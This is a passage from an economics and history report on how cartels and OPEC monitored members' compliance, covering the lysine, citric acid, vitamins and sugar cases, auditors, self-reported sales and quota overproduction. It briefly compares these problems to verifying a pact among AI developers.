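In the paper's numerical example, perfect collusion would raise profits 12.5% above the competitive level. If the firms can adjust 100 times a year, that gain is at most about 1.5%. This limit holds even though, in a more realistic version of the model, the firms can tell at a glance from the price whether they are colluding. They know that the agreement is failing but have no affordable way to punish it.

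The first condition matters because some evidence comes as distinct events, such as a leaked invoice, which is far more likely to turn up if somebody has cheated. Pearce and colleagues found that when the events are bad news like this, members can keep up some cooperation even with very frequent checks. If the events are good news, members have to punish each other when nothing happens. Nothing usually happens over a short interval, so cooperation fails.

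*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a repeated output game with noisy prices. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing output. The advantage that quick reactions ought to give players in colluding disappeared when monitoring was imperfect.

The cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, had the same problem in the 1990s. It first tried to police a target price. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American member, Archer Daniels Midland, whose representative answered that "one can point a lot of fingers." The company was overproducing, but this couldn't be proved from the price alone. The cartel then began collecting each member's output figures every month. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that this removed two of their three conditions, since the evidence now came in monthly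 totals and could be traced to each producer.

### Evidence that identifies the cheater

A general price war punishes the innocent along with the guilty, as Saudi Arabia's price wars within OPEC did. Making a suspect pay the others would keep the money within the group, but if members see only a shared price, these payments give the recipient a reason to cheat. Suppose A must pay B whenever the price is low. A then has a reason to restrain its output, but B profits from a low price and has a reason to overproduce. If B must pay A instead, A has a reason to overproduce. Making both pay an outsider would restrain both, but the group would lose the money, as it does in a price war.

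Separate evidence on each member removes this conflict. Suppose that two members can each measure the other's output, with as much noise as there was in the monthly price. The measured output of a member crosses the limit in 15.9% of months if that member complies and in 30.9% if it cheats. Each time this happens, that member pays the other 100. If both comply, each pays 15.9 a month on average and receives the same amount back. A cheater pays 15 more a month, which cancels its gain. False alarms are as common as before, and an innocent member pays about twice a year, but the group loses nothing, whereas under the general war each member lost 15.9 a month even though nobody had cheated.

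A cartel can identify a likely cheater without measuring output directly. Ellison, drawing on work by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, gives the example of two firms, one selling mainly in the eastern United States and the other in the west. If prices fall further in the east, the eastern firm is more likely to have cheated, and the cartel can shift some of that firm's market share to the western firm without starting a price war. Capacity limits can also help identify the cheater. If two firms take turns supplying the market and the active one is already producing all it can, only the idle firm can have caused an unexpected glut.

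Identifying the cheater matters even more to a pact among AI developers than to a cartel. If all the members responded to every suspicious sign by resuming the work they had agreed to hold back, each false alarm would expose outsiders to the danger the pact was meant to reduce. A penalty aimed at one developer would leave the restraints on the others in place.

Targeted penalties still depend on the accused member agreeing to pay. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the threat of ending the agreement can enforce payment when the future profits from cooperation are much larger than the sum due. A cartel that fines its members therefore needs to be able to threaten a general price war if a member refuses to pay.

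## Self-reported sales, auditors and compensation

In many of the illegal cartels of the 1980s and 1990s, members sold to industrial customers at privately negotiated prices. They couldn't see their rivals' prices or sales, so each member reported its own sales to the others every month or quarter. The cartel compared these reports with the quotas, and members that had sold too much compensated those that had sold too little. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, studied about 20 cartels that the European Commission had ruled on, mostly between 2000 and 2004, and found some form of compensation in at least eight. Harrington warns that these cartels may have been less effective than the ones the authorities never caught.

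### Quotas, scorecards and buy-ins

The lysine cartel adopted this system after an agreement on price alone had failed. By Harrington's account, the price rose to $0.98 a pound after November 1992 but had fallen to $0.68 by March 1993. The five producers had discussed dividing the market but couldn't agree how. Sewon, a Korean member, wanted each firm's allocation to follow its sales in the previous year, which would have rewarded overselling. Although the members had no working agreement on quotas until late 1993, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) gives the following allocation for 1992, in tons.

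| Producer | World | Share of world total | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 40% | 34,000 |
| Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) | 48,000 | 26% | 5,000 |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 11% | 13,500 |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 3% | 5,000 |

Each month, the members of the lysine cartel telephoned or mailed their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an executive at Ajinomoto. Mimoto kept a running "scorecard" of sales in four regions and worldwide, which the members discussed at quarterly meetings. Under a rule of "guaranteed buy-ins", any member that ended the year above its quota had to buy lysine from members that were below theirs.

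Terrance Wilson of ADM explained the point of the rule at a March 1994 meeting in Hawaii that the FBI secretly filmed. If ADM could be sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, he said, it would charge the agreed price, and "I frankly don't care what you sell it for."

Suppose, with invented figures, that lysine costs $1,500 a ton to make and the cartel price is $2,500. One member offers new customers a price of $2,400 and takes 1,000 tons of business from a rival, for an extra profit of $900,000. At the end of the year it has to buy 1,000 tons from that rival at $2,500. This costs it $1 million more than making the lysine itself, which equals the profit the rival had lost. The cheater is therefore $100,000 worse off than if it had not cheated. But if it reports only half of the extra sales, it has to buy only 500 tons, and it gains $400,000.

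Buy-ins were also easy to disguise, because producers in these markets often bought from each other for ordinary reasons. Harrington and Skrzypacz found no record of the prices cartel members paid, so we don't know how heavily the buy-ins penalized overselling.

Harrington judges that collusion in lysine was highly effective once the quotas were in place. Monitoring may not be the only reason. *An Inside Look At A Cartel At Work* (Griffin, 2000), a US Justice Department speech about the FBI's tapes, describes an October 1993 meeting at which an ADM executive threatened to retaliate if the others rejected ADM's plan for dividing the market.

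ADM also belonged to the citric acid cartel, which ran from 1991 to 1995. Its five members set market shares, from 32% for Haarmann & Reimer down to 5% for Cerestar, based on their average sales over the previous three years. By the seventh of each month, they reported their sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company and cartel member. Roche's office then telephoned the members with the figures for each firm and region. Roche added its own sales after seeing the other four reports, so it was in the best position to submit a figure that suited it. Independent Swiss auditors also checked the figures.

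In November 1991, the members found that Haarmann & Reimer was well above its quota and ADM was below by a similar amount, so they decided that Haarmann & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from ADM. Haarmann & Reimer was reluctant, and Roche's head of vitamin marketing, who chaired the cartel, had to warn that a refusal would undermine the trust on which the cartel depended. Harrington reports that Haarmann & Reimer eventually compensated ADM.

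The members disliked such purchases and used the monthly figures to avoid them. When ADM fell behind on its lysine quota, the other producers slowed their sales until it caught up. In the vitamins cartels, which called their quotas a "budget", managers responsible for vitamins A and E spoke by telephone every week and exchanged sales figures for each country every month. A producer that was ahead of its quota had to slow its sales, and it had to buy from the others only if it was still well ahead at the end of the year. According to Griffin, the vitamin producers' own documents show that over a decade they nearly always kept to the market shares they had agreed.

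Steelmakers in five territories had already agreed to such payments in 1926, when they signed the International Steel Agreement. It gave Germany 40.45% of their combined output and France 31.89%, and divided the rest among Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar. The cartel measured each territory's production every month. A territory that exceeded its quota for the quarter paid $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 per missing ton. Producing another ton therefore cost a territory money even when it was below its quota, because it lost $2 in compensation. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that the contract didn't specify what would happen if a member refused to pay.

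### Why a member would report honestly

Harrington and Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that, for any number of firms, punishments that fall equally on all of them fail when total demand is fixed. This explains why these cartels needed payments and couldn't rely on price wars alone. Whenever a small price cut makes one lopsided division of the market more likely, it makes others, with the same shares held by different firms, less likely. An equal punishment is the same for all of these divisions, so the price cut doesn't change the expected punishment. If total demand responds slightly to price, equal punishments can support prices only slightly above the competitive level.

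An equal punishment for both firms can still work when customers all go to the cheapest seller, however small the difference in price. A cheater then takes the whole market, so the punishment can deter cheating as long as one firm rarely gets all the customers by chance. For two firms with a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of a permanent price war deters cheating only if both get customers in at least 56% of the periods when their prices are equal. Two customers choosing at random would split between the firms only 50% of the time, which is too seldom, but three would do so 75% of the time.

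Payments work in the more usual case because they rise with every sale. Suppose each of five members pays 8 for every unit it sells, and the other four share the money equally. A member that takes a sale from another member pays 8 and loses the 2 it would have received if the other had made the sale. Each such sale therefore costs it 10 on top of production, so it charges a higher price. If all members sell the same amount, the payments cancel out and everyone keeps the benefit of the higher price.

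In the 2007 paper, the members can see each other's sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 paper they can't, so they have to rely on reports:

1. Each member privately sets its price.
2. Each member learns its own sales, but not anyone else's.
3. All members report their sales at the same time.
4. Each member pays a fixed amount for every unit it reported, and the others share the money.
5. The agreement either continues or collapses. The lower the total of the reported sales, the more likely it is to collapse.

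The last step makes members report honestly. A member that under-reports its sales pays less, but it also makes total sales look low, which puts the agreement at risk.

To continue the example, suppose that total demand varies unpredictably between 80 and 100 units and averages 90. The discount factor is 0.95, and the payments raise the price by 10. If the chance of collapse rises by 0.421 percentage points for every unit by which the reported total falls short of 100, the agreement is worth 2,000 more to each member than competition. Hiding one unit then saves a member 8 in payments, but the expected loss from a collapse rises by

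0.95 × 0.00421 × 2,000 = 8.

The member gains nothing by understating its sales, and it would lose if the chance of collapse were slightly higher. Exaggerating its sales doesn't help either, because it would pay 8 more for each invented unit and the reported total might exceed 100. Everyone would know that such a total was impossible, and in the model that also puts the agreement at risk.

Keeping reports honest makes the agreement much less valuable to its members. Demand is usually below 100, so the agreement has an average 4.2% chance of collapsing each period even when everyone reports honestly. If the members could see each other's sales, they wouldn't need the threat of collapse, and the agreement would be worth 3,600 to each of them instead of 2,000. A temporary price war could replace the permanent collapse, but the cartel would then have price wars from time to time even though nobody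 had cheated, as in Green and Porter's model.

The scheme works only if demand is fairly steady. When the competitive price is a fixed margin above cost, average demand must exceed (n − 1)/n of the highest possible demand, where n is the number of members. That is 50% for two members and 80% for five. In the example, average demand is 90% of the maximum. If it were only 80%, the collapses would cancel the entire gain from colluding. Only unexpected changes in demand matter, since members can allow for growth and the business cycle. Harrington and Skrzypacz think unexpected changes were probably small for commodities such as lysine. If members know total demand exactly, they can tell at once when somebody has lied, because the reported sales don't add up to that total.

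There is good evidence that cartels used quotas, reports and payments, but little evidence that members discussed what would happen if total reported sales were low. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members tacitly understood that implausible reports or a refusal to pay could end the cartel. Their model therefore shows that honest reporting could have been in each member's interest, but not that this is why members reported honestly when they did.

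### Fides and AC-Treuhand

Sending figures to a competitor requires trusting it, so producers of organic peroxides, which are used to make plastics and rubber, hired an outsider instead. Three of them signed a written cartel agreement in 1971, and the cartel lasted until 1999. The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) called it the longest-lasting cartel the Commission had ever uncovered.

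Fides, a Swiss trust company, worked for the cartel until 1993, when the consultancy AC-Treuhand took over. According to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), the two firms collected and processed data on the three producers' business and sent them the results. They also stored secret documents, including the 1971 agreement, and booked meeting rooms in Zurich. They reimbursed the producers' representatives for travel, which kept the trips out of the producers' own accounts. Switzerland is outside the European Union, so the Commission's inspectors couldn't search the two firms' offices.

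Harrington quotes a passage from the cartel agreement under which the producers exchanged uncertified sales figures every quarter, and any producer above its quota had to adjust its sales over the rest of the year. A producer that sold too little could ask for compensation, and the others would then buy its product at a price that made up for its lost profit.

AC-Treuhand told the court that the producers sent it their past sales in tons for each product category, and that a separate company audited these figures every three to six months. AC-Treuhand said it then told each producer the size of the market and that producer's own share, but nothing about its rivals. It argued that these statistics were lawful and unrelated to the cartel. However, it admitted that until 1995 or 1996 it had calculated how far each producer was from its quota, and that it had kept two producers' copies of the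 cartel agreement in its safe.

This account came from a company defending itself, and it conflicts with that of AKZO, the producer that confessed to the Commission and received immunity. AKZO said that AC-Treuhand was continuously involved in the cartel's yearly meetings. AC-Treuhand replied that AKZO was diverting attention from its own role. It said that AKZO had run a separate exchange of detailed sales figures from 1993, by fax and at working meetings, and that AC-Treuhand's employees had attended only about six of more than 60 meetings, most of those only in part. If AC-Treuhand was right, the producers checked each other directly in the cartel's last years, and AC-Treuhand's audited figures mattered little. The court upheld the Commission's finding that AC-Treuhand shared liability for the cartel.

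The European Commission (2009) found that AC-Treuhand had also organized the main meetings of two cartels in additives for plastics and provided its Zurich premises for them. One cartel met monthly and the other quarterly.

### What the reports left out

As Harrington and Skrzypacz put it, a firm can prove that it made a sale but not that it didn't make one. A cartel member suspected of exaggerating its sales can produce invoices or let the others call its customers. A member suspected of hiding sales has no such proof, because it could have withheld some of the invoices. AI developers would face the same difficulty, since full records of every training run a developer had declared wouldn't show that there had been no others.

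Ajinomoto, whose own executive kept the lysine scorecard, took advantage of this. According to a company memo from January 1994, it hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, almost 5% of its worldwide quota for 1992. The memo included the line "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Cheil told the European Commission that it had also continually understated its sales, though it may have claimed this in the hope that misleading the cartel would count in its favor.

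The lysine producers reported their own sales for 1994, so the figures can't show whether they kept to their quotas. In January 1995, they were pleased to find that the reported sales almost matched the quotas. ADM, for example, reported 68,334 tons against a target of slightly over 67,000. But a producer that was hiding sales would also have reported a total close to its quota.

Auditors provided only a partial check on reported sales. Griffin says that in most cartels the "auditor" was an executive at a member firm who only compiled what the others sent in. Some cartels did hire independent accountants, but Harrington and Skrzypacz say this was unusual and know of no documented case in a purely American cartel. Even an independent auditor relies on the records it is shown, which may leave out sales that a company books as internal transfers.

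Cartel members learned more when they could visit a rival or consult a source the rival didn't control. In the European carbonless paper cartel, an employee of one producer, AWA, doubted the sales figures of another, Sarrió, and got permission to audit them on Sarrió's premises. The European Commission later compared the figures exchanged at a cartel meeting with actual sales and found them accurate. In the cartel for sorbates, a type of food preservative, official statistics showed that Japan exported more than the Japanese members had declared, a difference the members called "grey material". The Japanese producers couldn't check Hoechst, the German member, in the same way because they couldn't get equivalent figures for it.

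Members could also cheat in ways that the reports didn't measure. The makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, had set prices for standard sizes, with a 10% premium for 28-inch electrodes and 40% for 30-inch ones. Showa Denko then introduced a 28.75-inch model and sold it at the 28-inch price. The market leaders demanded that it charge the 30-inch price or withdraw the model, and Showa Denko withdrew it.

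Even honest reports from members didn't cover producers outside the cartel. Between 1992 and 1994, the citric acid cartel's share of world output fell from 70% to 52% as Chinese producers expanded. Members agreed to win back particular customers with low prices, but this failed to stabilize the cartel, and they increasingly accused each other of cheating. In vitamin B2, Roche and BASF dealt with a smaller outsider, the American producer Coors, by buying its output. Roche contracted for 115 tonnes in 1993, half of Coors's capacity, and BASF took 43 tonnes of this from Roche.

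Takeda, a Japanese member of the vitamin C cartel, proposed buying up the Chinese supply in the same way, but the other members refused. Instead, they agreed to cut their quotas by 2.2% to 2.5%, and Takeda complied only after the other three threatened to end the cartel. Chinese output kept growing, the price had fallen by about a third by 1995, and the cartel had collapsed by 1996 at the latest.

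## How much members should see of each other's business

Cartels have differed widely in how much their members told each other. The vitamin producers exchanged detailed sales figures, while the organic peroxide producers, by AC-Treuhand's account, learned only the market total and their own shares. One of the best-documented attempts at collusion got by with almost no individual sales figures, even though withholding them looks like a mistake if members fear cheating.

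### The Sugar Institute's rules

In December 1927, 14 companies with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. They had more refineries than they needed, and secret discounts were cutting into their margins. Louis Placé, vice president of a mid-sized Philadelphia refiner called McCahan, wrote over 500 pages of notes on the institute's meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930. Only about six colleagues saw the notes. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses them to work out how the refiners policed each other.

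The institute never set prices, output or market shares. Refiners already announced their prices publicly, and a price cut took effect at once while an increase took effect a day later. Buyers therefore waited after a cut to see whether other refiners would match it, which they often did within minutes. An open cut won no customers, so a refiner that wanted to take business had to do it secretly. The institute wrote rules to close off the places where a discount could hide:

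- **Damaged sugar.** A refiner could sell sound sugar to a favored customer and invoice it as damaged. Members had to report the amount, location, reason and price of every such sale.
- **Storage.** A broker that also ran a warehouse could undercharge a buyer for storage, and the refiner could repay the broker by sending it other business. The institute barred brokers from combining the two activities.
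- **Delivery.** A buyer that took delivery late saved on storage and kept the old price if the price had since risen. The institute required delivery within 30 days.

The institute also banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. This uniformity was expensive, because the institute refused even profitable requests that might conceal discounts, such as delivery by barge to large buyers in Buffalo who would have paid the higher rail rate for it. Even so, the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds compared with the previous three years, which more than doubled their markup as a share of the price. Higher prices also attracted outsiders, and imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, grew from under 0.5% of US consumption to almost 15% in 1933.

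### Which figures the refiners would share

Each week, members sent their production and delivery figures to the institute's staff, who replaced the refiners' names with code letters and sent back totals. A refiner could use the totals to work out its market share and see how demand was changing in each state.

Sales figures were more sensitive, because they would quickly show how much business a refiner had won after a price change. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) describes how the attempt to pool them failed. American Sugar Refining, the largest member with about a quarter of the market, said its bookings were no one else's business, and three other refiners stopped reporting. The institute then gave the sales totals only to members that contributed. That did little to persuade the largest refiners, probably because they could already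 infer a good deal about the market from their own figures. As members dropped out, the totals also revealed more about those that remained. By May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting, and the institute gave up the attempt.

When only two firms contribute to a total, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, note that for this reason Japan's competition authority refused to let two makers of titanium sponge exchange even totals.

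The refiners did share individual figures on undelivered contracts. A refiner that still had many of these near the 30-day limit would probably miss it, so the others could threaten to relax their own deadlines before it did. Genesove and Mullin found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting, in which American and Spreckels accepted dummy delivery instructions from the grocery chain A&P and counted those contracts as settled. National had refused similar instructions from A&P, so it could recognize the trick. It threatened to stop reporting, but agreed a week later to continue if everyone reported honestly.

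### Accusation before retaliation

Members usually raised suspicions at a meeting before anyone retaliated. In March 1929, American accused Federal of secretly cutting its price by loading barges without charge. Federal replied that "free on board" literally included loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice as proof that Godchaux had sold to a banned broker. Placé examined it and decided it reflected only Godchaux's bookkeeping, though he still expected the sugar to reach that broker eventually.

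Genesove and Mullin describe a consistent pattern in how refiners responded to cheating, though they don't calculate how often refiners retaliated. A refiner that committed an isolated violation typically confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the matter ended there. If the cheating continued or was open, the others copied it. When one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail shipments, for example, the others did the same. Members threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread.

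While the members in Green and Porter's model accept mistaken punishments so that nobody cheats, the refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing anyone by mistake. One reason was that a violation was weak evidence that the refiner had chosen to cheat, since independent brokers, who earned a commission on every sale, had more to gain from secret discounts than the refiners did.

The refiners also rarely inferred cheating from shifts in business, the method Stigler had studied. In nearly 100 meetings, Genesove and Mullin found only four incidents that even resembled inferring cheating from market shares or compensating a member for lost share. The refiners preferred to use invoices and investigators' reports.

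Besides exposing cheats, meetings let members settle what the rules meant, close loopholes, and explain their actions in advance. When the Savannah refinery had to change its terms to meet competition, it waited for a board meeting and told the others why. Godchaux's representative later praised Savannah for this, because surprise announcements had provoked retaliation.

Experiments support the idea that talk helps people collude in ways that better data would not. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) describes a game in which cooperation could last if players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play helped them collude most, and promises also helped.

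### When buyers can see the figures too

Publishing prices lets buyers shop around, but it also shows sellers what their rivals charge. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes economists' disagreement over whether this transparency is good for efficiency. Denmark's competition authority expected transparency to help when it decided in October 1993 to publish what customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, because manufacturers had high list prices and gave confidential discounts.

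Denmark's competition authority collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions, for two grades of concrete. For each plant it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that the average price of these grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2%.

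The change was clearest around Aarhus, where four plants supplied most of the market. The first figures came out on April 8 and the second set on July 5. Prices at the four plants rose by 20–25% between April and July and then stayed roughly level. At first they varied by up to 30% around their average, but by the end of the data the variation was only 2–4% and the largest discounts had disappeared.

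Albaek and colleagues considered several other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But production was still below its 1991 level, and plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose much less in the other two regions, where the published figures either covered fewer of the competing plants or came from plants too far apart to compete much.

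The study's main weakness is that it has no comparable prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority had some earlier data but refused to release them. It stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose.

Research on gasoline allows a better comparison. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, studied a Chilean rule that made filling stations post their prices on a public website. The rule took effect at different times in different areas, so Luco could compare stations already covered with those not yet covered. Margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, and by less where drivers searched more for low prices. Publishing prices is therefore most likely to help sellers collude where buyers ignore the published prices.

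### Reports that nobody can verify

The Danish figures came from invoices, but cartel members often have only each other's word. Awaya and Krishna showed that even unverified reports can allow collusion that would be impossible without communication. Their work concerns markets where demand is rather variable, according to *Collaborative Research: Communication, Cartels and Collusion*, a summary of their project. The argument relies on rivals' sales rising and falling together more closely when they charge the same price than when one secretly undercuts the others.

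In an invented example, two firms each have high sales half the time and low sales half the time. If both comply, their sales match in 90% of periods. If one cheats, the other's sales are low 55% of the time, regardless of the cheater's own sales. Cheating gains a firm 15. The firms could start a price war when a firm's own sales are low, or they could report their sales to each other simultaneously and start a price war when the reports differ.

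| What starts a price war | Chance if both comply | Chance if one cheats | What a war must cost to deter cheating | Average cost of false alarms per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sales at the other firm | 50% | 55% | 300 | 150 |
| Reports that differ | 10% | 45% | 43 | 4.3 |

A cheater can lie, but it doesn't know what its rival will report. Its best guess is always "low", which is wrong 45% of the time. A firm that complies has no reason to lie, because its own sales are the best guide to what its rival will report. Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme required payments and fairly steady demand. This scheme requires neither, but it fails if the firms' sales are unrelated even when they charge the same price.

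Individual reports may not be necessary either. Awaya and Krishna (2020) show that publishing only the firms' total sales can allow nearly perfect collusion in markets where collusion would otherwise be difficult.

### When members are better off not knowing

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion for cartels whose members each keep to a home market. Detailed data can expose cheating and help members set prices, but it also helps a potential cheater choose where and when to break the agreement.

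Suppose a cartel member charges its home customer 150 when local demand is strong and 120 when it is weak, and the two are equally likely. Another member can supply that customer at a cost of 100. If the other member doesn't know the state of demand, it can bid just under 120 and earn about 20 for certain, or bid just under 150 and win half the time, for an average of about 25. If it sees the home producer's recent figures and demand changes slowly, it can wait for a strong period and earn nearly 50. The threat of retaliation must then outweigh a gain of nearly 50 instead of about 25.

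A similar problem could arise in a developer pact. Proof that a rival has stayed within a training limit helps enforce the pact, but details of the rival's research progress could show a developer when it would gain the most from breaking the pact.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result assumes that a member always notices when another enters its home market, that it needs no data from other markets to set its own best price, and that members know each other's costs, so they can punish a cheater as harshly as possible. Under these assumptions, extra data help only cheaters. If members sometimes miss an intrusion, or need outside data to set prices, a moderate amount of information can work best. Awaya and Krishna assume instead that a firm can hardly tell on its own that a rival has cheated, so exchanging information supplies the missing evidence.

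According to an older result, better information can't hurt a cartel if all members see the same signals and act only on them, because they could agree to ignore any extra information. This reasoning doesn't extend to what a member learns privately, because nobody can make the member ignore it.

Some cartels hid members' figures from one another. Makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed a calculator around at meetings in Italy so that each could add its sales and everyone saw only the total. Members of the European copper tube cartel shared a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries, then switched in 1998 to totals from a statistics bureau. Both cartels divided up markets or customers, as the theory requires. But the best evidence that copper producers could easily detect intruders is a system of national certification labels that is documented only until 1995, before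 the switch. Another possible explanation is that members were more willing to report when rivals couldn't see their figures. Three of four cartels known to have pooled their data this way protected home markets, compared with ten of 20 others, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

A bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori offers more direct evidence. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner found in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) that when the ring feared defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the members that had agreed to lose. A member that knows the winner will bid 100 can bid 99 and take the contract. If the winner is equally likely to bid anything from 90 to 100, a defector that bids 95 wins only half the time.

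Delaying disclosure can serve the same purpose as secrecy, because old figures still reveal past cheating but are less useful for finding the next opportunity to cheat. This advantage shrinks where conditions change slowly. Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, shows that a cartel that can wait for its evidence can sustain collusion through secret monitoring and infrequent coordination, even with flexible output and noisy prices. Sannikov and Skrzypacz had found collusion impossible in that setting. A trade association could run such a scheme by passing messages between the firms.

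## OPEC quotas and chronic overproduction

OPEC's members are governments, so they can negotiate quotas openly without being prosecuted, and outside analysts publish regular estimates of what each member produces. Few illegal cartels had information this good. Yet members have often exceeded their quotas since OPEC introduced them in 1982, and the other members have usually known roughly which ones were overproducing.

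### How OPEC sets and checks quotas

A quota normally starts from a baseline, which is either a country's output in a reference month or an estimate of how much it can produce. Ministers agree on a total cut, and each member's quota is its baseline minus its share of that cut. In April 2020, for example, Saudi Arabia and Russia each started from 11 million barrels a day and agreed to produce about 8.5 million. (Russia belongs to OPEC+, the larger group that OPEC formed with other producers in late 2016.) With a cut of that size, every extra 100,000 barrels of baseline gives a member about 77,000 more barrels of quota, so members argue hard over baselines. OPEC decides by consensus, and *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014) points out that this effectively gives every member a veto.

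Members report their own production, but a member that is overproducing has a reason to underreport. OPEC therefore also averages estimates from several outside organizations, which it calls secondary sources. The group chooses these sources itself, with advice from OPEC's staff. In 2022 OPEC+ dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents mainly oil-importing countries, and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. In February 2025 it replaced Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration with three private data firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Averaging reduces the effect of any one source's mistakes, but the group can still drop a source whose estimates it dislikes.

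Some of these firms track tankers by satellite, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on government reports. But tracking measures only exports, so to estimate production, an analyst has to add the oil that the country refined at home or put into storage and subtract any it took out. Transfers between ships at sea make cargoes harder to trace. Abu Dhabi rapidly expanded such transfers in 2026 to get its crude past the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026).

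The Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee, made up of ministers from OPEC and its partners, compares the production estimates with the quotas. It can press a member to explain itself, ask for a plan to make up for overproduction and call a meeting of the whole group, but it can't fine anyone. *OPEC Theater*, a 2023 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overstates its case in saying that OPEC has no system to monitor production. Its claim that OPEC has no established way to enforce the quotas is better supported.

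### The auditors of 1985

OPEC once tried more intrusive monitoring. In March 1983, its members had agreed on a benchmark price of $29 a barrel and a joint ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day. Four months later, a senior delegate accused Nigeria, Iran and the United Arab Emirates of breaking their quotas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC affirms spring pact but argues over violations* (1983). Members were also giving secret discounts, some hidden in barter deals.

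In December 1984, all 13 governments approved a watchdog council of five oil ministers under Saudi Arabia's Ahmed Zaki Yamani, as Seymour, in *OPEC Endorses Watchdog Body to Monitor Price and Production Discipline*, reported. The council hired a Dutch accounting firm, Klynveld Kraayenhof, to monitor both prices and production. To verify exports, the accountants gave Lloyd's of London a contract to track tankers, according to MEES's *OPEC Auditors Ask Lloyds to Track Tankers*. (MEES is the Middle East Economic Survey, an oil industry newsletter.)

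The audit depended on members opening their books. Demott's *Twinkle, Twinkle, Fading Star*, in *Time*, reported that by mid-1985 several members, including Iran, were still refusing to give the accountants the information they needed to find out who was cheating. The council later postponed the price audit and continued to audit only volumes, according to MEES's *OPEC's MEC Puts Off Price Audit*. This left discounts unchecked, although they were harder for outsiders to see than output.

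OPEC revived the production audit after a new agreement in December 1987. MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988) describes a plan for the same firm to monitor all 13 members simultaneously and report monthly. A second round of visits in May covered the 12 members that had signed the agreement. Independent inspection of oil producers was therefore feasible when governments consented to it. In 1985 members could refuse without penalty, so those with the most to hide had no reason to cooperate.

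### How often members exceeded their quotas

Colgan compared quotas with US government estimates of production from 1982 to 2009. The nine principal members exceeded their combined quota in 96% of months. On average they overproduced by 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. Iran exceeded its quota in 72% of months, the lowest share of any member, and Algeria in 100%, the highest. Saudi Arabia did so in 82%. Colgan also cites another researcher's estimate, for a different period, of an average excess of only 4%.

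Later figures from the Cato Institute cover shorter periods and look at members one by one:

| Source | Period | Producers | How often output exceeded quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colgan | 1982–2009 | Nine principal members combined | 96% |
| Cato Institute | 1993–2007 | OPEC members, averaged | 77% |
| Cato Institute | 2017–2022 | Six OPEC members with quotas mostly below capacity | 66% |

Much of the overproduction was too large to dismiss as measurement error. From 1993 to 2007, members exceeded their quotas by more than 10% nearly 30% of the time.

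Members also responded weakly when their quotas changed. In Colgan's data, when the combined quota changed by 100 barrels, output changed by about 15 barrels in the same month. The Cato Institute put the average response at 29% of the required change. Both figures leave out adjustments that members made gradually or before the quota officially changed, so they probably understate the effect of quotas somewhat.

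A country may produce less than its OPEC quota because it can't produce more, rather than because it is showing restraint. Between 2017 and 2022, three OPEC members had quotas above their production capacity in more than half of the months, and another two did in more than two-fifths. In those months, they could comply while pumping all they could. Colgan found that when members stayed within their quotas in earlier decades, the reason was often a strike or an accident. More recently, Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 against a quota of almost 10 million, as Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's energy infrastructure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*.

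Disputes over measurement can also hide the size of a violation. OPEC's secondary sources put the UAE's output in September 2026 at 3.917 million barrels a day, while the IEA expected 4.4 million. The UAE had left OPEC by then, but both figures were above the quota it would have had in May, the first by 14% and the second by 28%. The state oil company told Reuters that its data were wrong but offered none of its own.

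### Saudi Arabia's price wars

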